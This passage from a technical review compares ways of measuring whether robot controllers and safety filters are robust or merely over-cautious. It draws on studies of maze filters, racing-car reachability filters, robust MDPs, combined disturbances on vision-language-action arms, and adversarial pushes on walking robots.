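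The minimum applies only if the filter must catch every hazard. If the tester allowed the filter to miss two hazards in ten, it could accept cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe transitions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If B's two hazards and five of its safe transitions were in a separate cell, the overlap would drop to 15%, and with one cell per transition it would be zero. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents divided into the same number of cells, but not as an absolute measure of caution.

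### Three filters in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested three designs on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A block was placed at random and appeared only in the camera images. Each action consisted of five pushes, and if the filter rejected it, the ball braked. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

The first filter took the latent of an ordinary world model as input. The second used the latent of a world model also trained to predict whether actions were safe. The third had its own image encoder, trained only on the safety labels. Each filter used a small neural network to give every action a danger score and blocked actions that scored at or above a threshold.

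Mootz and colleagues scored one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%. This method, called conformal calibration, gave all three filters a miss rate of about 2%.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes stopped |
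|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 0.96–0.97 | 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 0.021 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 0.021 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

The figures for goals reached and stops come from runs with a planner and cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. An episode counts as stopped, the equivalent of a frozen robot, if the ball neither reached its goal nor touched anything within 60 actions. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all 150 episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced this to 7%. The other two filters reduced it further, to 4% and 1%, but they stopped the ball in most episodes.

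The intervention rate would have made the difference in caution look smaller, because justified refusals make up much of the rate for both filters. Hazards made up 16.8% of the recorded actions, so the filter on the ordinary world model would intervene on about 42% of all actions and the filter with the separate encoder on about 30%.

The filters had equal miss rates but were not equally safe against every hazard. The filter on the ordinary world model, one of the most cautious, accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter on the separate encoder. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished the scenes in none of the pairs, and the filter on the separate encoder did so in 86%.

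Missing information does not explain all the refusals. A reference filter that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder, probably because its danger score was less accurate. The planner still reached 74% of its goals with this filter. The refusal rates come from recorded random actions, and a planner proposes different ones. The separate encoder also used a different danger score in the planner runs, and with that score it refused 19% of the recorded safe actions.

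The study used one maze and did not inject disturbances. An action counted as safe if the ball stayed clear of the walls and the block in an undisturbed simulation. With disturbances that could knock the ball off course, some of those actions would be hazardous, and refusing them would be necessary caution.

The permitted miss rate also controls how cautious a filter is. When Mootz and colleagues lowered it to 0.2%, the filter on the ordinary world model refused 67% of safe actions and the one on the separate encoder refused 28%. At 20%, all three filters refused about 4%. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) changed a similar setting on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table. The objects stayed out of a forbidden area at both settings, but they stayed further from it when the permitted miss rate was lowered from 10% to 1%. This doesn't show that the extra distance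 was unnecessary, because 15 runs per setting without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 18%.

### A bound on needless intervention

Instead of counting needless interventions afterwards, a designer can try to limit them in advance. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, propose a filter that works as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
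2. From that state, it simulates N randomly drawn sequences of further actions.
3. If at least one sequence stays safe, the filter accepts the proposed action and stores a safe sequence as a fallback.
4. If none does, the filter applies the next action of the fallback it stored earlier.

The filter intervenes needlessly if a safe continuation exists but all N draws miss it. Park and colleagues therefore limit how common safe continuations can be when the filter intervenes. They prove that if

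N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, an intervention means that a random draw has at most a probability ε of being safe. A smaller ε makes the filter less restrictive, and a smaller β makes the guarantee more certain.

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, ln(1/β) is 36.84, so N must be at least 20 × 37.84 = 756.8, which rounds up to 757. This is more draws than necessary. If more than 10% of draws are safe, the chance that none of N independent draws is safe is less than 0.9^N, which falls below 10⁻¹⁶ at 350 draws.

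The guarantee has a large gap because ε is defined relative to the distribution from which the filter draws its sequences. Park and colleagues compared two such distributions, using 757 draws from each. The robot reached its goal when the draws were spread over several routes around the obstacles, but got stuck when they were concentrated around a single route. Both filters satisfied the guarantee with ε = 0.1. The stuck robot's filter did so because very few of its draws were safe, even though a safe route existed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is therefore not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

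Spreading out the samples reduced interventions more than adding samples did. On a grid of positions, the filter that concentrated its samples intervened at 5,730 positions, while the one that spread them out intervened at 4,672. Increasing the number of samples tenfold lowered the second count only to 4,549.

They also tested the filter with a learned controller for cars at a junction, using 100 cases each with three, four and five cars. Without the filter, 4, 12 and 15 cases ended in a collision. With it, none did, but the filter intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, if the reported intervention rates refer to cases. At least 4, 9 and 23 of these would have ended safely without it. With five cars, the filter intervened in at least 27% of the 85 cases that did not need it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the same definition of an unnecessary intervention for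 language models.

Counting by outcome avoids the dependence on the sampling distribution, but the tester has to rerun each case without the filter, which is rarely acceptable outside a simulator. Random disturbances also make a single rerun unreliable. A car may get through a junction safely without the filter only because no gust or skid occurred, and an intervention may still have been justified. The tester would have to repeat the case under many disturbances to find out how often the unfiltered car crashes.

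## Which measurements separate a robust controller from a merely cautious one?

Ranking controllers by failure rate favours those that hardly move, and ranking them by travel time favours those that take risks. If the two measurements are combined into one score, the ranking depends on how heavily each is weighted. In a hypothetical example, two robots cross a room with and without disturbances. Each trial ends in success, a timeout or a collision, which counts as a failure.

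| Robot and condition | Success (%) | Timeout (%) | Failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nominal | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| A, disturbed | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| B, nominal | 70 | 29 | 1 |
| B, disturbed | 68 | 27 | 5 |

Under disturbances, B has a lower failure rate than A, 5% against 15%, but A has a higher success rate, 80% against 68%. B also ranks higher by the share of nominal successes lost under disturbances, 3% against 18%. But this measure favours robots with few nominal successes, and a robot that succeeded in only one trial in a hundred could score perfectly.

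Suppose the tester makes A keep a larger distance from obstacles. A then succeeds in 78% of trials under the same disturbances, times out in 17% and fails in 5%. It now fails as rarely as B and succeeds more often, so B's low failure rate was not evidence of better control.

This conclusion holds however serious a collision is. If one collision counts as much as c timeouts, the total penalty per 100 disturbed trials is 5 + 15c for A with its original margin, 17 + 5c for A with the larger margin, and 27 + 5c for B. The larger margin is better than the original one if c is above 1.2. B is never the best choice, although it came first in two of the three rankings.

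### Comparing at equal failure rates

The example suggests a general method. The tester reports failures separately from lost performance (measured by timeouts, travel time or another metric), repeats the sweep at several levels of caution, and compares how much performance the controllers lose at settings where they fail equally often. Mootz and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they set three filters to miss about 2% of hazards and counted the safe actions each one blocked.

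The caution setting might be a distance from obstacles, a filter's threshold or the largest disturbance the design allows for. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) starts from avoidance logic that is trusted only for a given range of its parameters. That range would also limit how far a tester could usefully vary them. Many learned controllers have no such setting. For these, the tester can train several versions with different penalties for failure, but differences between training runs may hide the penalty's effect.

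Two controllers rarely have exactly the same failure rate at the available settings. If A used each of its two margins in half of the trials, it would fail in 10% of them and succeed in 79%, so linear interpolation between two measured settings gives a fair estimate of the rates between them.

Chance also affects the measured failure rate. Five failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11.3% at 95% confidence, and 50 failures in 1,000 trials narrow that range to between 3.7% and 6.5%. If a tester tries many settings and picks one that gave 5%, that result may have been luck, so it is safer to choose the setting in one batch of trials and measure its failure rate in another.

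The tester should also measure how much the chosen setting reduces performance when there are no disturbances. A robot keeps its larger margin even if it rarely meets a disturbance, and the figures above do not show how often A would time out without disturbances.

### Operating curves

Engineers who design warning systems face a similar trade-off, because a system that warns early prevents more accidents but also raises more unnecessary alarms. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, describes this trade-off with System Operating Characteristic curves. His doctoral thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, also covers how to evaluate such systems.

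In the lecture *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, which draws on Kuchar's material, Hansman explains the curve for aircraft and cars. The horizontal axis is the probability of an unnecessary alert, one where the operator would have avoided the hazard anyway. The vertical axis is the probability of a successful alert. Each alert threshold gives one point on the curve, and an ideal system would sit in the top left corner.

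In the car example, the system warns the driver

t = (r − d)/v

seconds before braking has to begin, where r is the distance to the hazard, d the braking distance and v the speed. At 20 m/s with a braking distance of 40 m, a warning 100 m from the hazard leaves 3 s. The most common response time is about 1.07 s, but some drivers take much longer, so a warning only 1 s ahead would come too late for most of them. Raising t prevents more collisions, but the system then warns more drivers who were about to brake anyway.

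Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better sensor can move the whole curve towards the ideal corner. Kuchar uses the curves to choose a threshold and to compare sensors. The equivalent for controllers is a plot of cost against failure rate, with one point for each caution setting. A's two margins are two points on one curve, and B's point lies on a worse curve. If two curves cross, which controller is better depends on how many failures are acceptable in the application.

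The right point on the curve can also change during operation. Hansman notes that a false engine-fire alarm is especially harmful during take-off, when the aircraft suppresses such alerts.

*Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) compares three warning systems for aircraft approaching parallel runways. One warns when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the approach paths. Another warns when it predicts a near collision. The third continually estimates the probability of a collision during an evasive climbing turn, and warns when that probability reaches 0.001. Lowering this threshold would make the system more cautious.

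They also point out that a needless warning can create a hazard, for example by sending an aircraft towards high ground. An operating curve that counted only collisions between aircraft would miss this risk. A safety filter's evasive action can also lead to a different kind of accident from the one it was meant to prevent, so the failure rate should include every serious outcome.

### The trade-off in theory

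For a sufficiently simple system, it is possible to calculate the whole curve. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. They give each controller π two scores:

P(π) = expected total reward under the nominal parameters

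R(π) = lowest expected total reward under any parameters in a given set

A controller is Pareto efficient if no other controller with the same R has a higher P. Xu and Mannor find these controllers by maximising

λP(π) + (1 − λ)R(π)

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only nominal performance counts, and at λ = 0 only the worst case does. When the rewards are uncertain but the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the solutions for all weights in one pass. The user can then look at the curve before deciding how much nominal performance to give up.

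One example is a machine that costs more to run as it wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known price or keeps it running at an uncertain cost. The policy with the best nominal performance has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%, to 25.68, but raises the nominal cost by about 12%, to 18.76.

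Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also notes. Xu and Mannor show why with a process that splits at random into two branches. Late in the process, the controller can choose between a guaranteed reward of 5 and a gamble that yields 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. They look for the controller with the highest sum of nominal and worst-case reward.

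On one branch, the process always reaches the fork. The gamble is better there, with a sum of 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10 for the certain reward. On the other branch, the process bypasses the fork under the nominal model, for a reward of 10, and reaches it only in the worst case. The certain reward is then better, with a sum of 10 + 5 = 15 against 10 + 4 = 14 for the gamble. The best choice at the fork depends on which branch the process took, so a controller that uses only the current state cannot make the best choice on both branches.

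This dependence on history can make the exact curve intractable to compute. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017) similarly offers the user a choice of several policies, none of which is better than another on every measure. Wind, friction and payload all affect transitions, so anyone testing real controllers will usually have to trace the curve by experiment.

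How much robustness a controller can gain by giving up nominal performance varies greatly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a case with only two possible models, where the best controller for one can do about as badly as an arbitrary controller under the other. By contrast, in an example in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), optimising for the worst case raises the worst-case reward only from 85.46 to 86.62, so a cautious design would gain little however much nominal performance it gave up.

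### Taking the collision penalty out of the reward

Many training rewards include a penalty for failure, so the mean return mixes safety with efficiency. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) tried to separate the two in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated car had to keep to a lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The reward depended on the car's speed, position and heading, and on how gently it steered and accelerated. Leaving the road counted as a collision, which gave a reward of −5 and ended the episode.

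Each controller ran 500 times, and the collision rate was reported separately from the average reward without the collision penalty. Excluding the penalty removed only part of the overlap between the two measures, because a car that leaves the road also misses the reward for the rest of the episode. A full episode has 200 steps, and the best controller earned about 400 points per episode under an adversary. At that rate, a car that leaves the road halfway through misses about 200 points, 40 times the collision penalty. Reward per second of driving would have separated the two measures better.

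Ma and colleagues compared an ordinary controller with four that trained against an adversary, which could disturb steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. Two used RARL and two used neural fictitious self-play, where each side trains against the average of the other's past behaviour. In one version of each method, the adversary gained exactly what the controller lost. In the other, it also earned a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the limit, which encouraged it to start with weak disturbances and strengthen them as the controller improved.

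Self-play with the bonus gave the safest controller, with no collisions under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Ma and colleagues then limited how fast the car could steer, and in a separate test changed the distance from each axle to the car's centre of mass. In both tests, this controller had fewer collisions than the ordinary one but a slightly lower reward.

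Most of the other adversarially trained controllers did worse than the ordinary one on both measures. This suggests that caution was not the cause, because a more cautious controller would normally collide less. A single score would have shown only that these controllers did worse. Ma and colleagues suspect that the adversary became too strong for the controller to learn from.

The success of self-play with the bonus is harder to interpret. It had fewer collisions than the ordinary controller but earned slightly less reward. That trade may have been worthwhile, or a larger collision penalty might have made the ordinary controller just as safe with a smaller loss of reward. Each controller was tested at only one level of caution, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

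### Caution or poor training?

Glossop and colleagues found an even larger loss of nominal performance when they varied the strength of RARL's adversary on the cart-pole. The table gives root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Test | PPO | RARL, adversary 0.01 | RARL, 0.1 | RARL, 0.5 | RARL, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal condition | 0.22 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 2.98 | 6.85 |
| Weak action noise | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3.59 | 2.11 | 7.09 |
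| Strong action noise | 0.26 | 0.34 | 5.03 | 2.28 | 6.46 |
| Weak taps | 20.14 | 16.48 | 21.73 | 8.08 | 9.51 |
| Strong taps | 25.54 | 27.38 | 26.93 | 11.46 | 12.74 |
| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.62 | 17.86 | 18.02 | 5.79 | 6.33 |

With the strongest adversary, RARL's error is 6.85 in the nominal condition and 6.33 with changed parameters, while PPO's error rises from 0.22 to 17.62. RARL performs badly even in the nominal condition, although its relative loss makes it look almost perfectly robust.

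The table suggests that poor training is a more likely cause of the nominal loss than caution. The controller trained at adversary strength 0.5 beats the one trained at 1.0 in all six tests, so the extra nominal error at 1.0 came with no benefit. The controller trained at 0.1 does worse than PPO in every test. Glossop and colleagues note that an overpowered adversary can easily undermine learning, and RARL also needed more training than PPO to converge.

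The task is to hold the pole upright with the cart at the centre of the track, and a cautious controller has no obvious reason to stay away from that position. Moving less might be safer on a task with a distant goal, but here it is hard to see how an error 32 times PPO's could protect against anything.

Much of RARL's loss in nominal performance was also avoidable, because a controller can tolerate the changed cart-pole at least as well as RARL without giving up nearly as much. The most risk-averse version of WCPG, the algorithm that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, had an error of 5.66 with changed parameters and only 0.59 in the nominal condition.

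Recordings of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the applied force would show whether the controller moves cautiously and keeps a margin or loses control. Survival rates would show how often the pole falls. The most direct test would be to train the controller further, first with a weaker adversary and then with the original one. If its nominal error fell and its tolerance of changed parameters stayed the same, the original loss in nominal performance would have come from incomplete learning. This test would need several training seeds, because the nominal error does not rise steadily with the adversary's strength.

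### A filter that assumes the wrong grip

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) varied a caution setting and the matching physical parameter independently. The paper's filter keeps a fast car inside a corridor. A neural network estimates the safety value of a state, given the shape of the track ahead, an assumed friction coefficient and an allowance for disturbances. A low assumed friction makes the filter pessimistic because it implies little grip.

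At each step, the filter predicts the next state for each of 129 possible commands, discards the commands that would reduce the safety value too quickly, and applies the remaining command closest to the proposed one. If none remains, a recovery controller trained together with the safety-value network takes over. Sahin and colleagues deliberately tuned the car's main controller badly, so without the filter the car left the corridor in every trial.

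The experiment paired nine values of true grip, from 0.52 to 1.32, with nine values of assumed grip over the same range, with 30 trials for each of the 81 pairs, or 2,430 in all. When the two values matched, the car stayed in the corridor in all 30 trials at every grip, although 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% at any one grip.

| Assumed grip | Trials in which the car left the corridor |
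|---|---|
| 0.62 | About 90% |
| 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.82 to 1.02 | 0% |
| 1.12 | 43% |
| 1.22 | About 90% |

The filter failed almost equally often when its assumption was 0.2 too low or 0.2 too high, but for different reasons. The intervention rate fell steadily from 92% at the most pessimistic assumption tested to 60% at the most optimistic. An optimistic filter overestimates how well the car can recover, so it intervenes too little and too late. The car still leaves the corridor under a pessimistic filter, even though that filter intervenes often.

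Sahin and colleagues explain that commands suited to a slippery road can make a car with more grip leave the corridor. This is probably partly because the filter predicts the effect of each command from the assumed grip. If the tyres grip better than assumed, a hard turn can swing the car further than predicted, towards the opposite edge. A pessimistic filter is also likely to reject all 129 commands more often and hand over to the recovery controller, which changes the steering and drive force as fast as it can. A car at speed on a bend has no action that is safe whatever the grip, unlike a robot in a room, which might be able to stop safely.

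An overly pessimistic controller can be both slower and less safe, and would then look like a badly trained one in a plot of reward against collisions. Varying the grip that the controller assumes distinguishes the two, because if pessimism was the cause, assuming more grip will increase reward and reduce collisions.

On slippery roads, overestimating grip was more dangerous than underestimating it. At a true grip of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73% of trials, while assuming 0.52 led to violations in 17%. So when grip on a slippery road is uncertain, it makes sense to choose a low estimate.

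The table also shows that it can be risky to choose the setting with the fewest interventions among those with equal failure rates. Assumed grip values of 0.82, 0.92 and 1.02 all gave no violations, and 1.02 would be chosen because interventions fall as assumed grip rises. But the next value tested gave 43% violations. If the grip can vary during a drive, the failure rate has to be measured across the whole range of grip the car may meet.

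### Filters built for each condition

A filter that covers many conditions may be more cautious than one built for a single condition. To measure how much more cautious, Sahin and colleagues compared their filter with separate versions built for each grip. They also tested a version built only for a grip of 0.92, and a pessimistic version that used the lowest safety value within 10% of the assumed grip. Each table cell gives the share of trials with a violation, the intervention rate and the average speed in completed trials.

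| Filter | Grip 0.6 | Grip 0.92 | Grip 1.2 | Grip 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built only for 0.92 | 100%, no completed trials | 0%, 72.4%, 13.41 m/s | 33.3%, 76.3%, 14.16 m/s | 53.3%, 88.0%, 17.22 m/s |
| Pessimistic version | 0%, 74.3%, 8.72 m/s | 0%, 71.6%, 13.17 m/s | 0%, 72.1%, 15.02 m/s | 0%, 75.0%, 18.84 m/s |
| One filter for all grips | 0%, 73.2%, 9.53 m/s | 0%, 73.6%, 13.27 m/s | 0%, 69.9%, 15.06 m/s | 0%, 68.9%, 19.01 m/s |
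| Built for each grip | 0%, 72.5%, 9.72 m/s | 0%, 72.4%, 13.41 m/s | 0%, 68.7%, 15.17 m/s | 0%, 66.9%, 19.17 m/s |

The last three filters had no violations, so their speeds can be compared at the same observed failure rate. Across the six grips tested, the single filter was only 0.7% to 2% slower than the specialised ones. The filter built for a grip of 0.92 was too pessimistic on grippier roads, where it failed more often, intervened more and was slower than the others.

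Sahin and colleagues also tested the filters on 11 tracks not used in training, with 30 trials on each at a grip of 0.92. The single filter averaged 13.07 m/s, against 13.16 m/s for filters built for each track. When the grip changed as well, the single filter still had no violations and was up to 0.45 m/s slower than filters built for each grip.

On the new tracks, the intervention rate alone would have made the more cautious filter look less cautious. The pessimistic version was 3% slower than the single filter, but it intervened at 72.3% of steps, compared with 74.2% for the single filter. A slower car may reach the edge of the corridor less often and need fewer corrections.

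### Tests on a real car

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed, dry test area with an estimated grip of 0.92. They told a professional driver to try to leave the corridor. The filter changed the driver's command 84.1% of the time while the car was moving, and near the edge it often reversed the steering. The car's centre of gravity stayed in the corridor in every session, at up to 20.8 m/s, but the safety condition ignores the width of the body.

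They repeated the test with assumed grips of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, all within the range that was safe in simulation, and the car stayed inside each time. They did not test the real car at 0.72 or 1.12, where the simulated failures began, so the results do not show how large an error in assumed grip it can tolerate.

The intervention rates from these drives are a poor measure of the drawbacks of caution. Two consecutive drives with the same assumed grip of 0.85 differed by 23 percentage points, while changing the assumption from 0.92 to 0.80 changed the rate by only 4 points. A human driver does not try to leave the corridor in the same way every time.

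An automatic racing controller provided a more repeatable test. Over ten laps of an oval, the filter trained on other tracks averaged 18.08 s per lap, one trained on the test site's layouts averaged 18.43 s, and one trained on other tracks and then adjusted with data from the site averaged 17.85 s. On a second, bean-shaped course, the filter trained on other tracks averaged 22.30 s and the one trained on the site's layouts averaged 22.38 s.

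Training on unfamiliar tracks therefore slowed the laps little, if at all. But all the filters used the same assumed grip and allowance for disturbances. To find out how much of the lap time was due to needless caution, Sahin and colleagues would have to reduce that allowance step by step and record the lap times and the first departures from the corridor.

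## Which failures does a random, one-at-a-time sweep miss?

A drone may fly well in wind and well with a payload but crash with both. A sweep that varies one disturbance at a time will not reveal this. Random gusts also rarely arrive at the worst moment, and a crash that happens once in a million flights will probably not occur in a test of a few thousand. To find such failures, testers combine disturbances, choose them deliberately, or make rare ones more common in simulation.

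### Disturbances in combination

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of trials under each of six disturbances applied separately. If the outcomes are independent, the share of starting states from which it passes all six tests is

0.9⁶ = 53%.

But the outcomes may not be independent. If the robot fails from the same 10% of starting states in every test, it passes all six tests from the other 90%. If it fails from a different 10% each time, with no overlap, it passes all six from only 40%. The six success rates would be the same in both cases. Both figures also describe disturbances applied one at a time, so a tester still has to measure what happens when all six act at once.

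*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) did this in simulation for six vision-language-action controllers, neural networks that read camera images and a written instruction and move a robot arm. The disturbances were a moved camera, changed lighting, a shifted starting position for the arm, degraded images, inaccurate arm movements and a paraphrased instruction.

To put such different disturbances on a common scale, they divided the change Δp in each parameter by a fixed scale σ and combined the results into a severity

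r = √(Σ (Δpᵢ/σᵢ)²).

The three severity levels were r = 2, 4 and 8. For the camera, σ is 3.48° for turning it around the scene and 4.77° for raising it, so turning it 8.4° and raising it 15.3° gives a severity of 4. Paraphrases have no such scale, so Sawada and Kasahara rewrote more of the sentence at each level. Disturbances of equal severity can still differ in difficulty. At r = 8, the UniVLA controller succeeded in 88.8% of trials with changed lighting but only 3.8% with a moved camera.

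The test used 40 tasks with ten starting states each, which gives 400 configurations. Each configuration had fixed values for all six disturbances. At every level, a controller attempted each configuration seven times, once with each disturbance alone and once with all six together at the same values. Three rates can then be compared:

- the product of the six separate success rates
- the share of configurations in which the controller passed all six separate tests
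- the share in which it passed the combined test.

For five of the six controllers, the second rate was higher than the product at every level. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT at r = 2. Some configurations are hard under several disturbances, so the failures overlap. (The sixth controller, PredVLA, almost always failed the combined test, and paraphrases alone were nearly enough to defeat it.)

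The combined test then moved the rate up or down again. At r = 4, SmolVLA's combined rate was 5.5 points higher than its rate for passing all six separate tests, so the product underestimated the combined rate by more than 5.5 points. VLA-JEPA's combined rate was 11 points lower than its rate for passing all six, which counteracts the effect of overlapping failures. A product close to the combined rate may therefore be a coincidence.

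The table counts the configurations in which the outcome changed.

| Controller and severity | Passed all six separately, failed combined | Failed at least one separately, passed combined | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, r = 2 | 9.75% | 8.75% | −1.0 points |
| UniVLA, r = 2 | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4.0 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, r = 4 | 13.5% | 13.75% | +0.25 points |
| π0.5, r = 4 | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7.0 points |
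| VLA-JEPA, r = 4 | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11.0 points |

At r = 2, 39 of VLA-JEPA's 52 failures in the combined test came from configurations where it had passed all six separate tests. The overall pass rates don't reveal this because they are nearly equal: it passed all six separate tests in 88% of configurations and the combined test in 87%. Disturbances can also cancel out, for example if the arm drifts left while the moved camera makes it aim too far right.

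Some of these changes could be luck. A controller that fails a random 5% of trials, whatever the disturbance, would pass all six separate tests in 74% of configurations. Its outcome would change in 29% of all configurations even if combining the disturbances had no effect. But about 25 of those 29 percentage points would be changes from failure to success, which is not the pattern in the table. This kind of luck is also unlikely to explain the results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, because they do not choose their actions at random.

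When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three controllers that act partly at random, the rates in the two middle columns changed by less than 3 points. The net change was less reliable, shrinking from −7 to −3 points for π0.5 at r = 4.

A combined test adds only one trial to the six that each configuration already needs, but it does not identify which disturbances caused a failure. Six disturbances have 57 combinations of two or more, so testing them all on 400 configurations would take 22,800 trials per level. A tester could start with the 15 pairs.

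### Disturbances chosen to cause failure

The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its size. Consider again the simple system whose error shrinks by 20% and changes sign at each step:

x(t+1) = −0.8x(t) + w(t).

Suppose every push w has a size of 1 and the controller fails if the error reaches 4.9. A constant push never produces an error above 1, and pushes with random signs produce a typical error of 1.7. But if each push has the same sign as −0.8x(t), their effects add up and the error approaches 5, passing 4.9 after 18 steps. Random pushes can cause a failure only if at least the last 14 alternated in sign, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192 at any given step. After a sweep with constant or random pushes, a tester would probably conclude that the controller withstands pushes of size 1.

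Nobody can work out by hand the worst sequence of disturbances for a neural network controlling a complex robot, so testers search for it. One way is to train an adversary like RARL's, with a fixed limit on its disturbances, while leaving the controller unchanged. The adversary can then treat the controller and robot as one system and steer it towards failure.

A search for failures can work without a second neural network. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) treats the search as a route-planning problem with a failure as the destination, and extends partial simulations instead of starting each test from scratch. Its experiments use a neural-network controller for a car that avoids obstacles.

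In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested each controller on simulated robots without disturbances, with random noise on its actions, and against an adversary trained to minimise the controller's reward. They trained the adversary ten times, with different random seeds. The table gives normalised returns for ordinary training, RARL and ROLAH, their own method, which trains the controller against the worst few of a group of adversaries.

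| Robot and training method | No disturbance | Random action noise | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Hopper, RARL | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Hopper, ROLAH | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah, RARL | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah, ROLAH | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

On HalfCheetah, RARL and ROLAH performed equally well under random noise, but under the trained adversary RARL's return was little more than a third of ROLAH's. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The adversaries also appear to push on the robot's body, as in RARL, whereas the random noise affects its actions. Some of the difference between the last two columns may therefore come from where the disturbance enters rather than how it is chosen.

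### Attacks on walking robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared random pushes with pushes chosen by a trained adversary under the same force limit. They simulated the four-legged robot ANYmal walking at 0.4 m/s on flat ground and limited the force to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests used a constant random push, random pushes at 0.5 Hz, maximum-force pushes in random directions at 0.5 Hz, and a single 0.2 s impact. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time.

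If the 1,000 trials were independent, they rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% for those random pushes. That can be true even though a sequence of pushes within the same limit reliably topples the robot. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary could change its push at every control step, while the random pushes changed much more slowly. In another experiment, an adversary limited to five changes per second still toppled the robot after 1.38 s on average, though it could also alter the robot's steering commands.

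In that experiment, Shi and colleagues also compared the adversary with people. They gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, using the same pushes and commands. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 s on average. So an engineer who pushes a robot for a few minutes without making it fall has learned little about its worst case.

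Shi and colleagues then attacked a much more robust controller from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground. The adversary could alter the commanded velocity by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3°, and push on its feet with up to 15 N. No single kind of attack could topple the robot, but any two together could. Testing each kind separately at the same limits would therefore have missed the weakness, even with an adversary choosing the disturbances.

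The attack with false orientation and altered commands also worked on the real robot, though Shi and colleagues stopped the robot just before it fell, to protect the hardware. When they scaled the orientation error down to 2°, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality. An adversary trained for the smaller limit might have found a different attack, so this result does not establish a robustness margin of 2°. The 3° limit is realistic, because the robot's own orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor.

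The adversary's reward also affected which failures it found. Shi and colleagues penalised the adversary for every step the robot survived and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the body and overloading the joints. When they instead trained an adversary to minimise the robot's walking reward, as Dong and colleagues did, the robot walked badly but did not fall.

### The smallest change that causes failure

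An adversary shows whether a controller can fail within a limit. To estimate the robustness margin, a tester needs the smallest disturbance or parameter mismatch that causes failure. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, call this search minimum tolerance falsification. In symbols, the search looks for the deviation δ that minimises

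‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0

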